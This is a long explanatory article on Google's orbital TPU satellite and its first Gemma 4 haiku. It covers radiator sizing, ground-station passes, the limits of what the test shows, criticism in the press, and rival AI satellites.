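These areas count one side only, so a flat panel that emits from both faces can be half the size. In *Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026) models a one-megawatt system in much more detail and gets a similar figure of 2.5 square meters of radiator per kilowatt of computing, or 2,500 square meters in total.

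A radiator facing the Sun would have to be much larger, because a fresh white coating absorbs perhaps 20 percent of sunlight, or 272 watts per square meter. A radiator at 20 °C would then have only about 105 watts per square meter left for the chip's heat, so it would need some 9.5 square meters per kilowatt. A black surface in full sunlight would absorb more than three times what it emits at that temperature, so it would heat the satellite. The dawn-dusk orbit also helps with cooling, because the Sun stays on the same side of the orbit and a satellite can keep its solar panels facing the light and its radiators edge-on or in the shade. Turyshev calculates that if the remaining absorbed heat offsets a fifth of what the radiator emits, the radiator has to be 25 percent larger, and if it offsets two fifths, 67 percent larger.

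Because the heat a radiator emits rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, running it hotter is the most effective way to save area. Going from 20 to 60 °C shrinks the radiator by 40 percent. But the chip has to be hotter than the radiator, and *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* points out that heat shortens a chip's life, increases its leakage current and leaves its circuits less time to finish each step. Space radiation has similar effects on leakage and timing, so a hot chip in orbit would have less margin against both.

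Better coatings offer less room for improvement. *Efficiently Cooling Satellite Components in Space* (2026) describes how engineers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Telecommunications use very short laser pulses to roughen metal surfaces so that they emit more heat. This can greatly help bare metal such as polished aluminum, which has an emissivity of around 0.05 and would need almost 50 square meters to emit a kilowatt at 20 °C. But a coated radiator already has an emissivity of about 0.9, so even a perfect surface would emit only 11 percent more.

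### The objection that a vacuum can't cool anything

People often object to orbital data centers by arguing that chips can't cool down in a vacuum because space, though cold, contains nothing to carry the heat away. A vacuum flask keeps coffee hot for the same reason.

A satellite can lose heat in a vacuum by radiating it as infrared light, even though there is no air to cool it. A vacuum flask keeps its contents hot because it also has shiny walls, which emit very little infrared, whereas a radiator has a surface that emits it well. The satellite's solar panels already cool themselves by radiating heat. A panel that absorbs 90 percent of the sunlight falling on it takes in about 1,225 watts per square meter and turns about 270 of them into electricity. The other 955 watts become heat, which the panel emits from its front and back while settling at around 50 °C. Generating a kilowatt of electricity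 takes 3.7 square meters of panel, which emits about 3.5 kilowatts of heat, several times as much as the chip can produce.

The International Space Station has also used radiators to cool itself, on a larger scale, for many years, which shows that cooling in a vacuum is possible. Its radiators can reject about 70 kilowatts. A data center in orbit would need much more capacity, since a single rack of recent AI chips in a data center can produce more than 100 kilowatts.

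Some companies, by contrast, exaggerate the advantages of cooling in space. SpaceX lists "superior cooling" among the advantages of its planned AI satellite. A satellite can radiate heat into cold space without water or electricity for chillers, but it has to carry enough radiator area for every kilowatt it sheds. On the ground, a fan or pump can remove more heat from the same chip by moving more air or water past it. In orbit, once the radiator is as hot as the chip allows, shedding more heat requires a larger radiator.

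The constraint is therefore how much area and mass each kilowatt requires. Beals told NPR that the radiators are among the heaviest parts of the current satellite, and every kilogram adds to the price of launch. He said his team was working on more efficient ways to cool the chips. In Google's post a week before the launch, he had called cooling "a crucial research challenge."

A radiator's weight comes largely from the need to spread heat across it. The metal far from a heat pipe is cooler than the metal next to it, and so emits less heat. Engineers can add more pipes or use a thicker plate, but both are heavy. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* instead uses thin sheets of graphite, which conduct heat very well along their surface. In this preliminary design, a radiator of about 2 by 3 meters would get rid of about 2 kilowatts of heat, keep the electronics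 at about 80 °C and weigh only 5 kilograms, or less than a kilogram per square meter. Given what Beals says about a satellite that Google has built, a finished version seems likely to weigh more.

### From one chip to dozens

The prototype avoids much of this problem because it computes intermittently. If it made one full-kilowatt run per orbit, its average heat output from computing would be about 210 watts. With enough metal to absorb the heat of each run, it could release that heat gradually through a radiator of about 0.6 square meters at 20 °C. A refrigerator-sized box has around 6 square meters of outer surface, so even a radiator for the full kilowatt could fit on its sides.

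The dozens of TPUs on each of Google's eventual satellites would have to run almost all the time to be worth launching. If a satellite carried 48 TPUs, and each accounted for 500 watts including its share of the host computers and power losses, the satellite would use 24 kilowatts continuously. It would need about 89 square meters of solar panel and, based on the table's last column, between 42 square meters of radiating surface at 60 °C and 74 at 20 °C. It would do more than 200 times as much computing as the prototype would with one run per orbit.

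The radiator area a satellite needs grows in proportion to its power, but its surface area grows more slowly than its volume. Doubling the length, width and height of a box gives it eight times the volume and only four times the surface. A satellite full of chips therefore needs radiators that unfold after launch, with joints that can carry heat across a hinge. Heat pipes can also move only a limited amount of heat over a limited distance. The space station pumps ammonia through its radiators, and a large computing satellite might have to do something similar, though the Google team would prefer to avoid moving parts.

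Turyshev estimates that, in his base case, the panels, batteries and radiators would together weigh 29.4 kilograms per kilowatt of computing, and that the rest of the spacecraft would bring the total to between 34 and 59. For 24 kilowatts, that would be about 820 to 1,400 kilograms. SpaceX's planned AI1 satellite would have a wingspan of 70 meters and provide an average of 120 kilowatts of computing. SpaceX is aiming for 70 kilowatts per ton, or about 14 kilograms per kilowatt, which is less than half of Turyshev's lowest total. The company has a lot of experience building light satellites, but it has not yet shown that it can reach this figure with the radiators included.

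Satellites in a tight cluster could also make it harder for each other to shed heat, since a radiator loses less heat when it faces another warm object. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues raise this as a possible concern for satellites flying closer together than in their example, where neighbors come no closer than 100 meters. At that distance the effect is tiny, because even a neighbor with 100 square meters of surface directly facing the radiator would fill only about 0.3 percent of its view.

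A more radical way to save weight is to combine the solar panels, chips and radiators. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect large-scale production to lead eventually to such designs, much as smartphone makers combined many circuits on one chip. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) describes one, a 16-megawatt satellite made of thousands of identical panels in a long row. In each panel, the structure that supports the solar cells also spreads and emits the chips' heat. The heat travels only a short distance, and the cooling system has no moving parts.

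The drawback of a combined panel is that it would run hotter, because all the absorbed energy has to leave from the same surface. In an ordinary panel, the electricity leaves through a wire and becomes heat somewhere else. With the figures used above for a solar panel, combining the two would raise the panel's temperature from about 50 to about 70 °C, and the chips would be hotter still. Solar cells also lose efficiency as they warm, so the designers would need a somewhat larger panel to get the same power.

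## From launch to the first answer

The Falcon 9 carrying Google's satellite lifted off on Thursday, 1 October 2026. At 23:30 UTC that day, Beals announced that his team had made contact with the satellite and that it was working as expected. Early contact is a good sign because a newly released satellite has to operate automatically in its first minutes. It usually has to stop tumbling, unfold its solar panels and turn them toward the Sun before its battery runs down, often while no ground station is in view.

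### Four weeks of switching things on

Planet then commissioned the satellite, switching on and checking its systems one by one. It began with the bus, which provides power, pointing and radio contact. Planet says the bus is the same as Owl's, so the TPUs and their cooling are the unusual part of the spacecraft.

Because engineers can't open a satellite in orbit to look for a fault, they tend to switch on one part and check its current and temperature before switching on the next. If something goes wrong, they know which step caused it. The checklist for the computing payload included powering up "the host and TPU trays" and then running early machine learning tests, according to the Google announcement quoted in *Google's AI chip in orbit answers its first prompt with a haiku* (Rijo, 2026). The trays are removable boards, like those in a server rack, that hold the host computer and the TPUs.

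Stanciuc reports, citing TechCrunch, that testing the satellite's systems took about three weeks, which would mean it ended around 22 October. The haiku came after the machine learning tests, so it was not the payload's first calculation in orbit. Google hasn't described those tests or their results.

### The prompt and the poem

The team sent the first prompt in the last week of October. Google announced the milestone on Friday, 30 October, dating it only to "this week". Free Press Journal's *Google's Project Suncatcher Achieves Major Milestone* quotes Pichai as saying that the team sent up a command, booted the TPU, ran the prompt and received "our first complete response". Pichai didn't elaborate on "complete", which could mean that an earlier reply had arrived cut off or just that every step had worked.

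Google describes the prompt as a request for a haiku about being in space. Stanciuc, citing The Register, adds that the model had to write it as a TPU orbiting Earth. Gemma 4 produced this:

"Blue marble below / Data streams in silent grace / Starlight feeds my core."

The lines have the five, seven and five syllables that English speakers expect of a haiku. Hüber's *Projekt Suncatcher* reproduces the reply with a sparkles emoji at the end, which Rijo and Stanciuc leave out. The model wrote "my core" because Google had assigned it a viewpoint in the prompt.

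### What happens to a prompt on board

Google hasn't described the satellite's software in detail, but a language model handles a request in much the same way anywhere. The weights are already in the satellite's storage, and the host loads them into the TPU's memory at the start of a run. The prompt arrives by radio as text. The host splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number. The TPU uses these numbers to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the TPU repeats the calculation with the longer text until the model produces a token that marks the end. The host then turns the tokens back into text and stores it until the radio can send it.

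The haiku is only about 20 tokens long. The TPU has to read nearly all of the model's weights from memory to produce each token. If the chip is a Trillium, it can read about 1,600 gigabytes per second. A Gemma 4 model with 12 billion weights, stored in two bytes each, occupies 24 gigabytes, so the chip could produce at most about 67 tokens per second. At that rate, the haiku would take 0.3 seconds. Google says Gemma 4 also has a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, and this could add hundreds of tokens and several seconds. Even so, the calculation would take far less time than the wait for the satellite to come into view of an antenna.

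### A few minutes of contact

A ground station can exchange data with a low satellite only while the satellite is above its horizon. For a satellite that passes directly overhead, the contact lasts about

pass length = P × λ / 180°, where λ = arccos(R × cos ε / (R + h)) − ε

Here P is the satellite's orbital period, R is the Earth's radius, h is the altitude and ε is the lowest angle above the horizon at which the antenna gets a usable signal. For an altitude of 525 kilometers and a lowest angle of 10 degrees, λ is 14.5 degrees and the pass lasts just under eight minutes. Passes lower in the sky are shorter.

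Information Age's *Pings in space* (2026) gives the altitude as 800 kilometers, which would lengthen the pass to about 11 minutes. But the article cites no source, and it also lists dozens of TPUs per satellite, while other reports list four. Transporter flights usually release satellites between 500 and 600 kilometers, so the lower altitude seems more likely.

The satellite sent down the reply as it passed Svalbard, a group of Norwegian islands at 78 degrees north with one of the world's largest ground stations. The location suits this kind of orbit because the satellite comes close to the North Pole on every lap while the Earth turns underneath it. It rises above Svalbard's horizon on all 15 of its daily laps, though sometimes only just, whereas it would be in view of a station on the equator on about four.

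The amount of data the satellite can send in a pass depends on its radio speed, which Google hasn't published. The table uses two illustrative speeds, 1 megabit per second (reasonable for a link that mostly carries commands) and 200 megabits per second (reasonable for an imaging satellite's downlink). The model sizes are Google's estimates of the memory each model needs, so the files would be somewhat smaller.

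| Data | Size | Contact time at 1 Mbit/s | Contact time at 200 Mbit/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The haiku, with emoji | 75 bytes | 0.6 milliseconds | 3 microseconds |
| Smallest standard Gemma 4 model, 4 bits per weight | 2.9 GB | 6.4 hours | 2 minutes |
| Largest Gemma 4 model, 16 bits per weight | 69.9 GB | 6.5 days | 47 minutes |
| A data set of one terabyte | 1,000 GB | 93 days | 11 hours |

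Fifteen passes of eight minutes give two hours of contact a day at best. With that much contact, sending a terabyte would take almost six days on the fast link and three years on the slow one. Even the smallest model would take more than three days on the slow link, which is a good reason to load the model before launch.

Text remains easy to send even at large scale. If a million people were receiving answers at once, each at 50 tokens per second and four bytes per token, they would need a total of 1.6 gigabits per second. A million high-definition video streams at 5 megabits per second each would need about 3,000 times as much. An orbital data center that only answered written questions would mainly need an uninterrupted connection, through relay satellites or many ground stations. One that also handled video or took in training data would also need very high bandwidth. Google listed high-bandwidth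 communication with the ground among the engineering problems it still had to solve, according to Satellite Today's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot* (2025).

### Fitting a run to a pass

The TPU can run for only about 20 minutes at a time, so operators have to plan each run around the satellite's passes. They can, for example, start the chip a few minutes before the satellite comes into view, so that the model is ready when the prompt arrives. An eight-minute pass leaves about 12 minutes of the run for booting the chip and loading the weights. The operators can then receive the answer and reply to it during the same pass. The radio signal takes at most about 6 milliseconds each way.

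Operators can also send up a batch of prompts on one pass, let the TPU work through them elsewhere in the orbit, and collect the answers on a later pass. If the next pass is one orbit later, they wait almost an hour and a half. That is too slow for conversation, but it lets the chip generate more text. At 67 tokens per second, a full run would produce about 80,000 tokens, or roughly 320 kilobytes of text, which even the slow link in the table could send in under three seconds. The operators could also start the run whenever the battery is full and the hardware is cool, rather than during a pass, when the radio needs power too. If the ground station missed a pass, the text would still be in storage for the next one.

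Google hasn't reported which method it used for the haiku. In its announcement, it says it sent the prompt during "a ground-station pass" and places the reply near Svalbard, but it doesn't say whether both happened on the same pass or how much time separated them. Pichai describes the command going up before the TPU boots, which fits either method.

### Asking the satellite how it is doing

After the haiku, the team asked for limericks about space and tried what Google calls "telemetry prompts", which were about the payload's technical status. Telemetry is the data a spacecraft sends about its own condition, such as temperatures, voltages and error messages. Rijo points out that these prompts are closer to practical use than the poems.

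A language model can't detect the state of the machine it runs on. Its weights come from training on the ground and don't include the battery's current charge. For the model to give an accurate status report, software on the host has to read the sensors and write the values into the model's input, for example "TPU temperature 61 °C, battery 74 percent". The model can then summarize the values or point out one that looks wrong. Gemma 4 also supports function calling, in which the model writes a request in a fixed format, a program on the host carries it out, and the result goes into the model's input. Without either method, the model could still write that all systems were normal, because such statements are common in texts about spacecraft, and the operators couldn't tell from the wording that the report was made up.

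Google's announcement mentions the telemetry prompts in passing and doesn't explain how the measurements reached the model. The press accounts don't explain this either. Rijo understands that the team asked the model to describe the hardware it was running on. Hüber writes only that the team requested telemetry data, which any satellite can send without a language model. Neither quotes a reply that could be checked against the satellite's actual readings.

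Google DeepMind's *How Satlyt is building local AI for space with Gemma* describes tests in which another project, Satlyt, introduced common software errors into an image-processing program. Gemma received the telemetry, the system log and the stack trace (a record of what the program was doing when it failed), then wrote a short diagnosis and recommended what to do. In one case, this reduced the data to send by 64 percent, from 1,319 bytes to 469.

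The saving is large as a percentage but amounts to only 850 bytes, which even a very slow radio link of 9,600 bits per second could send in 0.7 seconds. It would matter if a satellite produced such reports constantly, or if the original logs were much longer. For a single fault, being able to read the explanation at once is probably more useful to an operator. The operator would still want the original data, because the diagnosis may be wrong.

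### What Google has not published

Rijo notes that the announcement of 30 October contains no performance data. It also omits the exact date of the first response, the type and number of TPUs, the altitude, the power supply and the reason for choosing Gemma. Journalists have since reported some of these details, including the four chips and the 1 kilowatt of solar power.

The model's size is one of the more important missing details. Gemma 4 comes in five sizes, which in their standard forms need from 2.9 to 69.9 gigabytes of memory, according to Google's documentation. The satellite runs one TPU at a time, so the model has to fit in the 32 gigabytes of main memory on a single Trillium chip. That rules out the largest model at 16 or 8 bits per weight, but its 4-bit version, at 17.5 gigabytes, would fit. So would the two smallest models at any precision, and those can run on a phone or a laptop.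 Writing a haiku is too easy a task to show which model was used.

Google hasn't published the speed in tokens per second either. That number would help show whether the TPU ran at its normal pace or the team had slowed it to save power and limit heat.

The energy per answer is also unknown, and it depends heavily on what one counts. If the satellite used a kilowatt for the 0.3 seconds in the example above, the haiku took 0.08 watt-hours. If the team started the TPU for a full 20-minute run at the same power and got only the haiku, it took 333 watt-hours, or 4,000 times as much. Neither number would represent a data center, which keeps its chips busy and spreads the energy used to start them over many answers.

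No error counts are available for the flight so far. Useful data would include how many flipped bits the memory had repaired, how often the host or the TPU had restarted, and whether the chip gave the same results in orbit as on the ground. Google could use the haiku to check whether the results match. Language models normally pick each token partly at random, but with the randomness switched off and the same software and settings, an identical TPU on the ground should produce the same text. Outsiders could attempt the same comparison if Google published the full prompt, the model version and the settings.

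By early December 2026, Google did not appear to have released any results from its planned heat and radiation tests either.

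## What the haiku shows, and the criticism it drew

Until those results appear, the haiku is the main public evidence of how a TPU works in orbit. It is strong evidence that the chip can run there, but an operator could learn little else from it.

### What a "Hello World" is for

Brian Kernighan and Dennis Ritchie made the phrase famous with their 1978 textbook on the programming language C, whose first example prints "hello, world". The program's only use is as a test. If the words appear, the compiler, the operating system and the screen must all be working. If they don't, the fault is almost certainly in the setup, because the program contains hardly anything to get wrong. Hardware engineers run a similar test on a new circuit board, often by making a light blink.

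新智元's *谷歌TPU在太空开机！Gemma 4开口第一句竟是首诗* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, likewise treats Google's poem as a "hello world", which shows only that the system runs. Even that requires a chain of working equipment. The table lists the links in that chain and some faults the poem would not have revealed.

| Link | What must have worked | What could still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch | One TPU, its host computer and the wiring between them survived the vibration | A cracked solder joint that breaks after more heating and cooling |
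| Power | The panels and battery supplied the chip while it started and answered | Too little power for a full 20-minute run |
| Boot | The host started, found the TPU and loaded its software | A start that succeeds only on some attempts |
| Model load | The weights survived in storage and reached the TPU's memory | A few flipped bits among billions of weights |
| Inference | The TPU did the arithmetic for about 20 tokens well enough to produce English | Small or rare errors |
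| Radio | The prompt went up and the text came down | Slow or unreliable transfer of large files |

Most serious faults in this chain would have produced gibberish or nothing. If one data line in the TPU's memory had broken, for example, the same bit would have been wrong in a large share of the weights, and the model probably couldn't have written a sentence. Smaller faults could have gone unnoticed. Flipping the last bit of one weight changes that weight by less than 1 percent, and the model has billions of others.

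A haiku is also a poor test for small faults because it has no single right answer. If an error had turned "silent" into "gentle", the line would still have had seven syllables and made as much sense. A long multiplication would have been a stricter test.

The engineers had already run machine learning tests on the satellite by then, so they probably learned little about the chip from the haiku. It added a demonstration of the full path from a person's question to a readable answer.

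### How little one success says about reliability

Suppose that each prompt fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting n good answers in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with n successes and no failures:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

At 95 percent confidence, one success shows only that the failure rate is no higher than 95 percent. A satellite that failed 19 times out of 20 would still have a one-in-20 chance of producing a good haiku on the first try. Ten successes in a row lower the limit to 26 percent, and it takes about 300 to lower it to 1 percent. The limericks and telemetry prompts count as further successes, and 新智元 reports that all of them went normally, as did the haiku. But Google hasn't said how many prompts it sent or whether any failed, so nobody outside the company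 can calculate the actual limit.

The poem is even weaker evidence of how well the chip tolerates radiation. If the TPU took 0.3 seconds to write it, the error rate from the beam test implies about a one in 12 million chance of a silent error in that time. Even at a thousand times that error rate, a chip would have finished the haiku without a silent error more than 99.9 percent of the time.

The chip's lifetime depends on its accumulated radiation dose. If its shielding matches the assumption in Google's paper, the chip had absorbed only about 12 rad by 30 October, or 1.6 percent of the dose expected over five years.

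Generating the poem also put little strain on the cooling system. A TPU and host drawing 800 watts for 0.3 seconds release 240 joules, which would warm ten kilograms of aluminum by about 0.03 degrees. Starting the chip and loading the model would have produced more heat. A proper test would run the chip under load for the full 20 minutes, and then again on the next orbit before the metal has had much time to cool.

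In the test, chips also did not exchange results or do useful work. A harder test would be to have the chip analyze satellite images every day and to check whether its results match those from a data center on the ground.

### A poem that could have come from a laptop

A small Gemma 4 model running on a laptop would probably write a similar haiku if asked for one from the viewpoint of a chip in orbit, so the text doesn't show where the model ran. The public has only Google's word that this haiku came from a TPU in space, while the engineers have the satellite's operating data.

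The critics discussed here don't dispute that the poem was generated in orbit, and there is no good reason to. The radio signal alone wouldn't prove it, though. Its frequency shifts as the satellite approaches and recedes, so a listener can tell that the transmitter is in orbit, but the satellite could be sending a poem stored on it before launch. The record of the TPU's power supply would be better evidence. A chip that reads billions of weights for every token draws much more current than an idle one, so the current should jump when the model starts processing the prompt and fall when it finishes.

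Google's team presumably has such a record from commissioning. Publishing it next to the poem would have taken one small graph.

### Measurements that would say more

The most direct check is to run identical prompts in orbit and on the ground, with randomness turned off, and compare the results bit by bit. The comparison should cover the raw numbers, because comparing only the text would miss most small errors. A slight error in the probabilities usually leaves the same token most likely. There are far too many raw numbers to send down, but the host can reduce them to a checksum, a short code that changes if any bit changes. At 32 bytes per token, the checksums for a full run of 80,000 tokens would total about 2.6 megabytes, which even a 1-megabit-per-second radio link could send in about 20 seconds.

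Both chips have to do the arithmetic in the same order, because rounding can make the result depend on the order. In the TPU's 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. If the ground computer used a different type of chip or a different version of the software, its results could differ from those in orbit even without a fault.

If a checksum differed, the operators could narrow down the cause by running the prompt again. If the second result matched the ground result, the error was probably temporary, such as a false pulse in the logic. If the same mismatch came back, they could reload the weights, and if it still came back, they would suspect damage to the chip. Several silent errors in the first week would be a clear warning, since the beam test suggests about two a year at most.

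An error count is hard to interpret without the radiation dose. The beam test produced about one silent error per 17 rad, so ten errors would be far more than expected after 10 rad but far fewer than expected after 1,000. Only the dose the chip absorbs while it is on is relevant, so the satellite would have to record radiation and running time together. Logging where each error happened would also help show whether errors cluster over the South Atlantic.

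Measuring an error rate to within about 10 percent takes around 100 errors, and one satellite is likely to have far fewer silent errors than that. Flipped bits that the memory repairs should be more common. At the rate *Safe-NEureka* gives for one type of memory in geostationary orbit, a TPU's 32 gigabytes would have about 17 flips in each 20-minute run. Even at a hundredth of that rate, a run on every orbit would yield some 900 flips a year. That would be enough for a good estimate if the memory reports them, but in the beam test it did so only above a threshold.

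Temperature curves would show how well the cooling works, because hardware that warms more slowly at the same power is shedding more heat. For example, if an 800-watt run warmed ten kilograms of aluminum by 2.7 degrees per minute, the radiator would be emitting about 400 watts. Google could compare these curves with those from the vacuum chamber. It could also repeat the measurement over the following months, because white radiator coatings tend to darken in space and absorb more sunlight.

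### "A very expensive haiku"

Thomas Claburn covered the poem for The Register on 31 October. His article, which Stanciuc links to, was presented as a story about "a very expensive haiku". Information Age made the same joke under a photograph of the team celebrating, calling the poem "the most complex and expensive haiku ever written".

Rijo notes that Google gave no mission cost in either of its October announcements, so "expensive" is a judgment made without a figure from Google. It is surely right compared with a haiku generated on a laptop, which costs a fraction of a cent.

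The satellite could never pay for itself by generating text. If it produced 80,000 tokens on every orbit for a year, the total would be about 440 million tokens, worth $440 at one dollar per million, a generous price for a small open-weight model. Answering many prompts at once might raise that a hundredfold, to $44,000, which would still be very little for a year of a satellite's work. Google can use the flight to learn whether to build larger satellites, so a fair complaint about waste would be that it will learn too little. That depends on the heat and radiation tests, and on whether Google could have learned the same things for less money with a vacuum chamber and a particle beam.

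Other critics object to the larger plan, regardless of how well the satellite works. According to TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?*, Google's own global head of data center energy, Amanda Peterson Corio, said after the launch that data centers in space could cost up to 100 times as much as those on the ground. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier called the idea "ridiculous" under current conditions.

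Ulrich Speidel, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, raised engineering objections in comments published in Almeida's *Could AI tech one day live in space?* (2 October 2026). He argued that research on the subject tends to give too little attention to cooling, weight and the limited radio spectrum for sending data to the ground. He estimated that a satellite would need about as much radiator as solar panel. This is the right order of magnitude but somewhat high for the cells and coatings Google has in mind, which need 3.7 square meters of panel and 1.7 to 3.1 square meters of radiating surface per kilowatt. He also objected that satellites in low orbit spend half their time in the dark, but this doesn't apply to a dawn-dusk orbit.

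Google had already acknowledged much of this. When it unveiled the project in 2025, it listed thermal management and the reliability of systems in orbit among the problems still to solve, Satellite Today reported. The haiku does not show that either problem has been solved.

### Publicity and a modest claim

Google clearly wanted attention for the poem. According to 新智元, Google joked that its TPU had phoned home from space, like the alien in *E.T.*, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX had launched the satellite, replied to Pichai with one word, "Cool".

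Google's technical claim was much more modest than its presentation. Google itself called the haiku a "Hello World", an engineer's name for a trivial test. TechRadar calls the claim of a first response from a TPU "carefully measured", since another company had already run AI models on a different chip in orbit. Rijo reports that Beals, in the same post, described the result as an achievement on "the long road ahead for this cosmic moonshot".

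The valid criticism is that Google published the poem but not the results of its earlier machine learning tests, which would have interested engineers more. Google could have released a temperature, a running time or the number of tokens per second on the same day, even if it reasonably wanted more time for the analysis.

Some supporters claimed more than Google did. Information Age wrote that Google had "confirmed the viability of running large-scale AI data centres in space". A three-line poem generated on one chip can't confirm that. The article also quotes Beals as saying that his team looked for the reason the idea wouldn't work and found that "it is possible", a much weaker claim. In 2025 Google's researchers had concluded only that neither fundamental physics nor insurmountable economic barriers ruled it out. On 19 November, almost three weeks after the haiku, *We're partnering with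 Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch* (Beals, 2026) still called the project a "long-term moonshot".

### Is one running chip a data center?

The same Information Age article is headlined "Google puts first AI data centre into orbit". TechCrunch called the spacecraft Google's "first data center satellite", and Stanciuc calls it a "prototype data centre satellite". The objection to such names concerns scale. TechRadar points out that a one-gigawatt AI campus on the ground draws about a million times as much power as the satellite generates.

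Google's announcements are more careful. At launch, Beals called the spacecraft a "prototype satellite", and in October he described the TPU as "data center class". That phrase is accurate for the chip, but a reader who skims may well think Google has a data center in orbit. "A satellite with a data center chip on board" would have been just as true and harder to misunderstand.

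## Earlier and rival AI satellites, and what Google was first to do

Beals claimed the first AI response from "a data center class TPU in orbit". Each part of that wording excludes something others had already done or might have done.

### What the wording excludes

Without "in orbit", the claim would be false, because TPUs on the ground answer prompts all day. Without "TPU", it would be false too. The American startup Starcloud had run a language model on an Nvidia data center chip in orbit in December 2025. People at Google knew this. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, congratulated the startup on the "First LLM contact from space", in a post that Starcloud displays on its website. (An LLM is a large language model.)

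The words "data center class" matter because Google also makes a much smaller TPU. The Edge TPU, meant for cameras and other small devices, does about 4 trillion 8-bit operations per second on 2 watts, and NASA engineers have designed a computer card for small satellites around it. A Trillium does up to 1,836 trillion, about 460 times as many. Without the qualifier, Google would have to show that no Edge TPU had ever done even a simple AI task in space.

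"AI response" means a reply to a prompt, which excludes the machine learning tests that the satellite ran before the haiku.

The claim, as qualified, is very probably true, but Google had little competition because it designs every TPU. Other chipmakers can claim similar firsts. For example, Firefly Aerospace's Blue Ghost Mission 2, which was due to launch in late 2026, would be the first to operate Nvidia's Jetson, a small AI chip for robots and cameras, in orbit around the Moon.

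### AI in orbit before Starcloud

Satellites ran neural networks years before they ran chatbots. The European Space Agency's Φ-sat-1, launched in September 2020, carried an Intel chip that draws a watt or two. The chip picked out cloudy images so the satellite wouldn't waste radio time sending them. Firefly has a similar reason for taking a Jetson to the Moon. Its previous lander sent back nearly 120 gigabytes of raw data in 2025, and scientists are still working through the images. Analyzing images on the spot can leave much less data to send.

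Language models came later. In 2024 the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton said it had run one aboard the International Space Station, on a computer that Hewlett Packard Enterprise had assembled from ordinary commercial servers. If so, Hassabis's "first LLM contact" was not the first, since it came more than a year later. OODA Loop's *‘Greetings, earthlings’*, a summary of a CNBC report, makes a safer claim, that Starcloud was the first to run an LLM on "a high-powered Nvidia GPU" (a graphics processor) in orbit. Google's claim is about as narrow.

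China had also launched a lot of computing power by then, if the developers' figures are right. In May 2025 it launched the first 12 satellites of the Three-Body Computing Constellation, a project of the research institute Zhejiang Lab and the company ADA Space. The developers said the 12 satellites could together perform 5 quadrillion operations per second, with up to 744 trillion on a single satellite, and that they carried an AI model with 8 billion weights.

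Starcloud launched an Nvidia H100, a chip that can do about 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second. OODA Loop reports that this is 100 times more powerful than any earlier GPU computing in space, which may be right. Starcloud's broader claim of "vastly more AI compute than has been in space before" is hard to reconcile with the Chinese figures, although those may count a different kind of arithmetic. Peak speeds are also a poor guide to how fast a chip runs a real model.

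### Starcloud-1

Starcloud, based in Redmond, Washington, launched its satellite Starcloud-1 in November 2025, having hoped to fly it that August. Before the launch, Robinson-Johnson wrote in *Why Eric Schmidt and Jeff Bezos Are High On Space Data Centers* that the refrigerator-sized satellite would be "almost comically under-powered" next to existing data centers. Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, expected it to run only the less demanding versions of Google's and OpenAI's models.

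Starcloud's H100 is comparable to Google's Trillium chip and was in orbit 11 months earlier. At 16-bit precision, an H100 peaks at roughly 750 to 1,000 trillion operations per second, depending on the version, and a Trillium peaks at 918 trillion. The H100 can hold a larger model because it has 80 gigabytes of main memory, compared with the Trillium's 32.

In December the satellite answered its first prompts. Starcloud says the model was "a version of Gemini", and NPR repeats this, but Hassabis and OODA Loop both name Gemma. Gemma is surely correct, since Google doesn't publish Gemini's weights. A Google model had therefore already generated text in orbit, on another company's chip, almost a year before the haiku.

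### A model trained on Shakespeare

That same month, Starcloud-1 also trained a language model. No one has reported that Google's satellite has done this. The model was nanoGPT, from a compact program that Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, wrote for training small GPT-style models. 新智元 reports that the model was trained on the works of Shakespeare.

Starcloud calls this the first training of an LLM by a spacecraft, although "large" is generous. A standard estimate of the arithmetic needed to train such a model is

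operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much again, which makes six operations in total.

The Shakespeare example that comes with nanoGPT trains a model with about 10.7 million weights that treats each character as a token. Training processes about 82 million characters, repeating the same text many times, and takes about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, an H100 could in principle finish in about five seconds. In practice it would take longer because small models use a big chip inefficiently. Karpathy's instructions give about three minutes on an A100, the H100's predecessor.

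Training a Gemma-sized model, however, would take the same H100 at least 27 years. In 2025, Google reported training a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion weights on 12 trillion tokens, which takes about 8.6 × 10²³ operations. Starcloud may have trained something larger than the standard example, but it doesn't give the model's size or the length of the run on its mission page.

A short run is also a weak test of radiation tolerance. At the silent-error rate from Google's beam test, a chip would have about a one in 20,000 chance of a silent error in three minutes. An H100 may be more or less sensitive than a TPU, but it would have to be thousands of times more sensitive for an error to be likely in that time.

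Even so, training a model is a better test than having one write a poem, because a serious fault tends to carry over into later training steps. Engineers can also compare the model's average prediction error during training with that of the same run on the ground. Starcloud's mission page doesn't give that figure, any temperatures or any error counts. It does include endorsements from Hassabis, whose company made Gemma; Karpathy, who wrote nanoGPT; and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who now runs a rocket company.

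Investors were impressed all the same. In the spring of 2026, Starcloud raised $170 million at a valuation of more than $1 billion.

### Cowboy Space and Reason-1

The rocket that launched Google's satellite also carried one from Cowboy Space, another company that wants to build orbital data centers. It was Cowboy Space's first satellite and one of 130 payloads on board, according to Boyle (2026) in *SpaceX’s rideshare launch kicks off milestone mission for Starfish Space’s first Otter*. NASA's *Transporter-18 SmallSats Encapsulation* (2026) gives the liftoff time as 11:32 a.m. in California.

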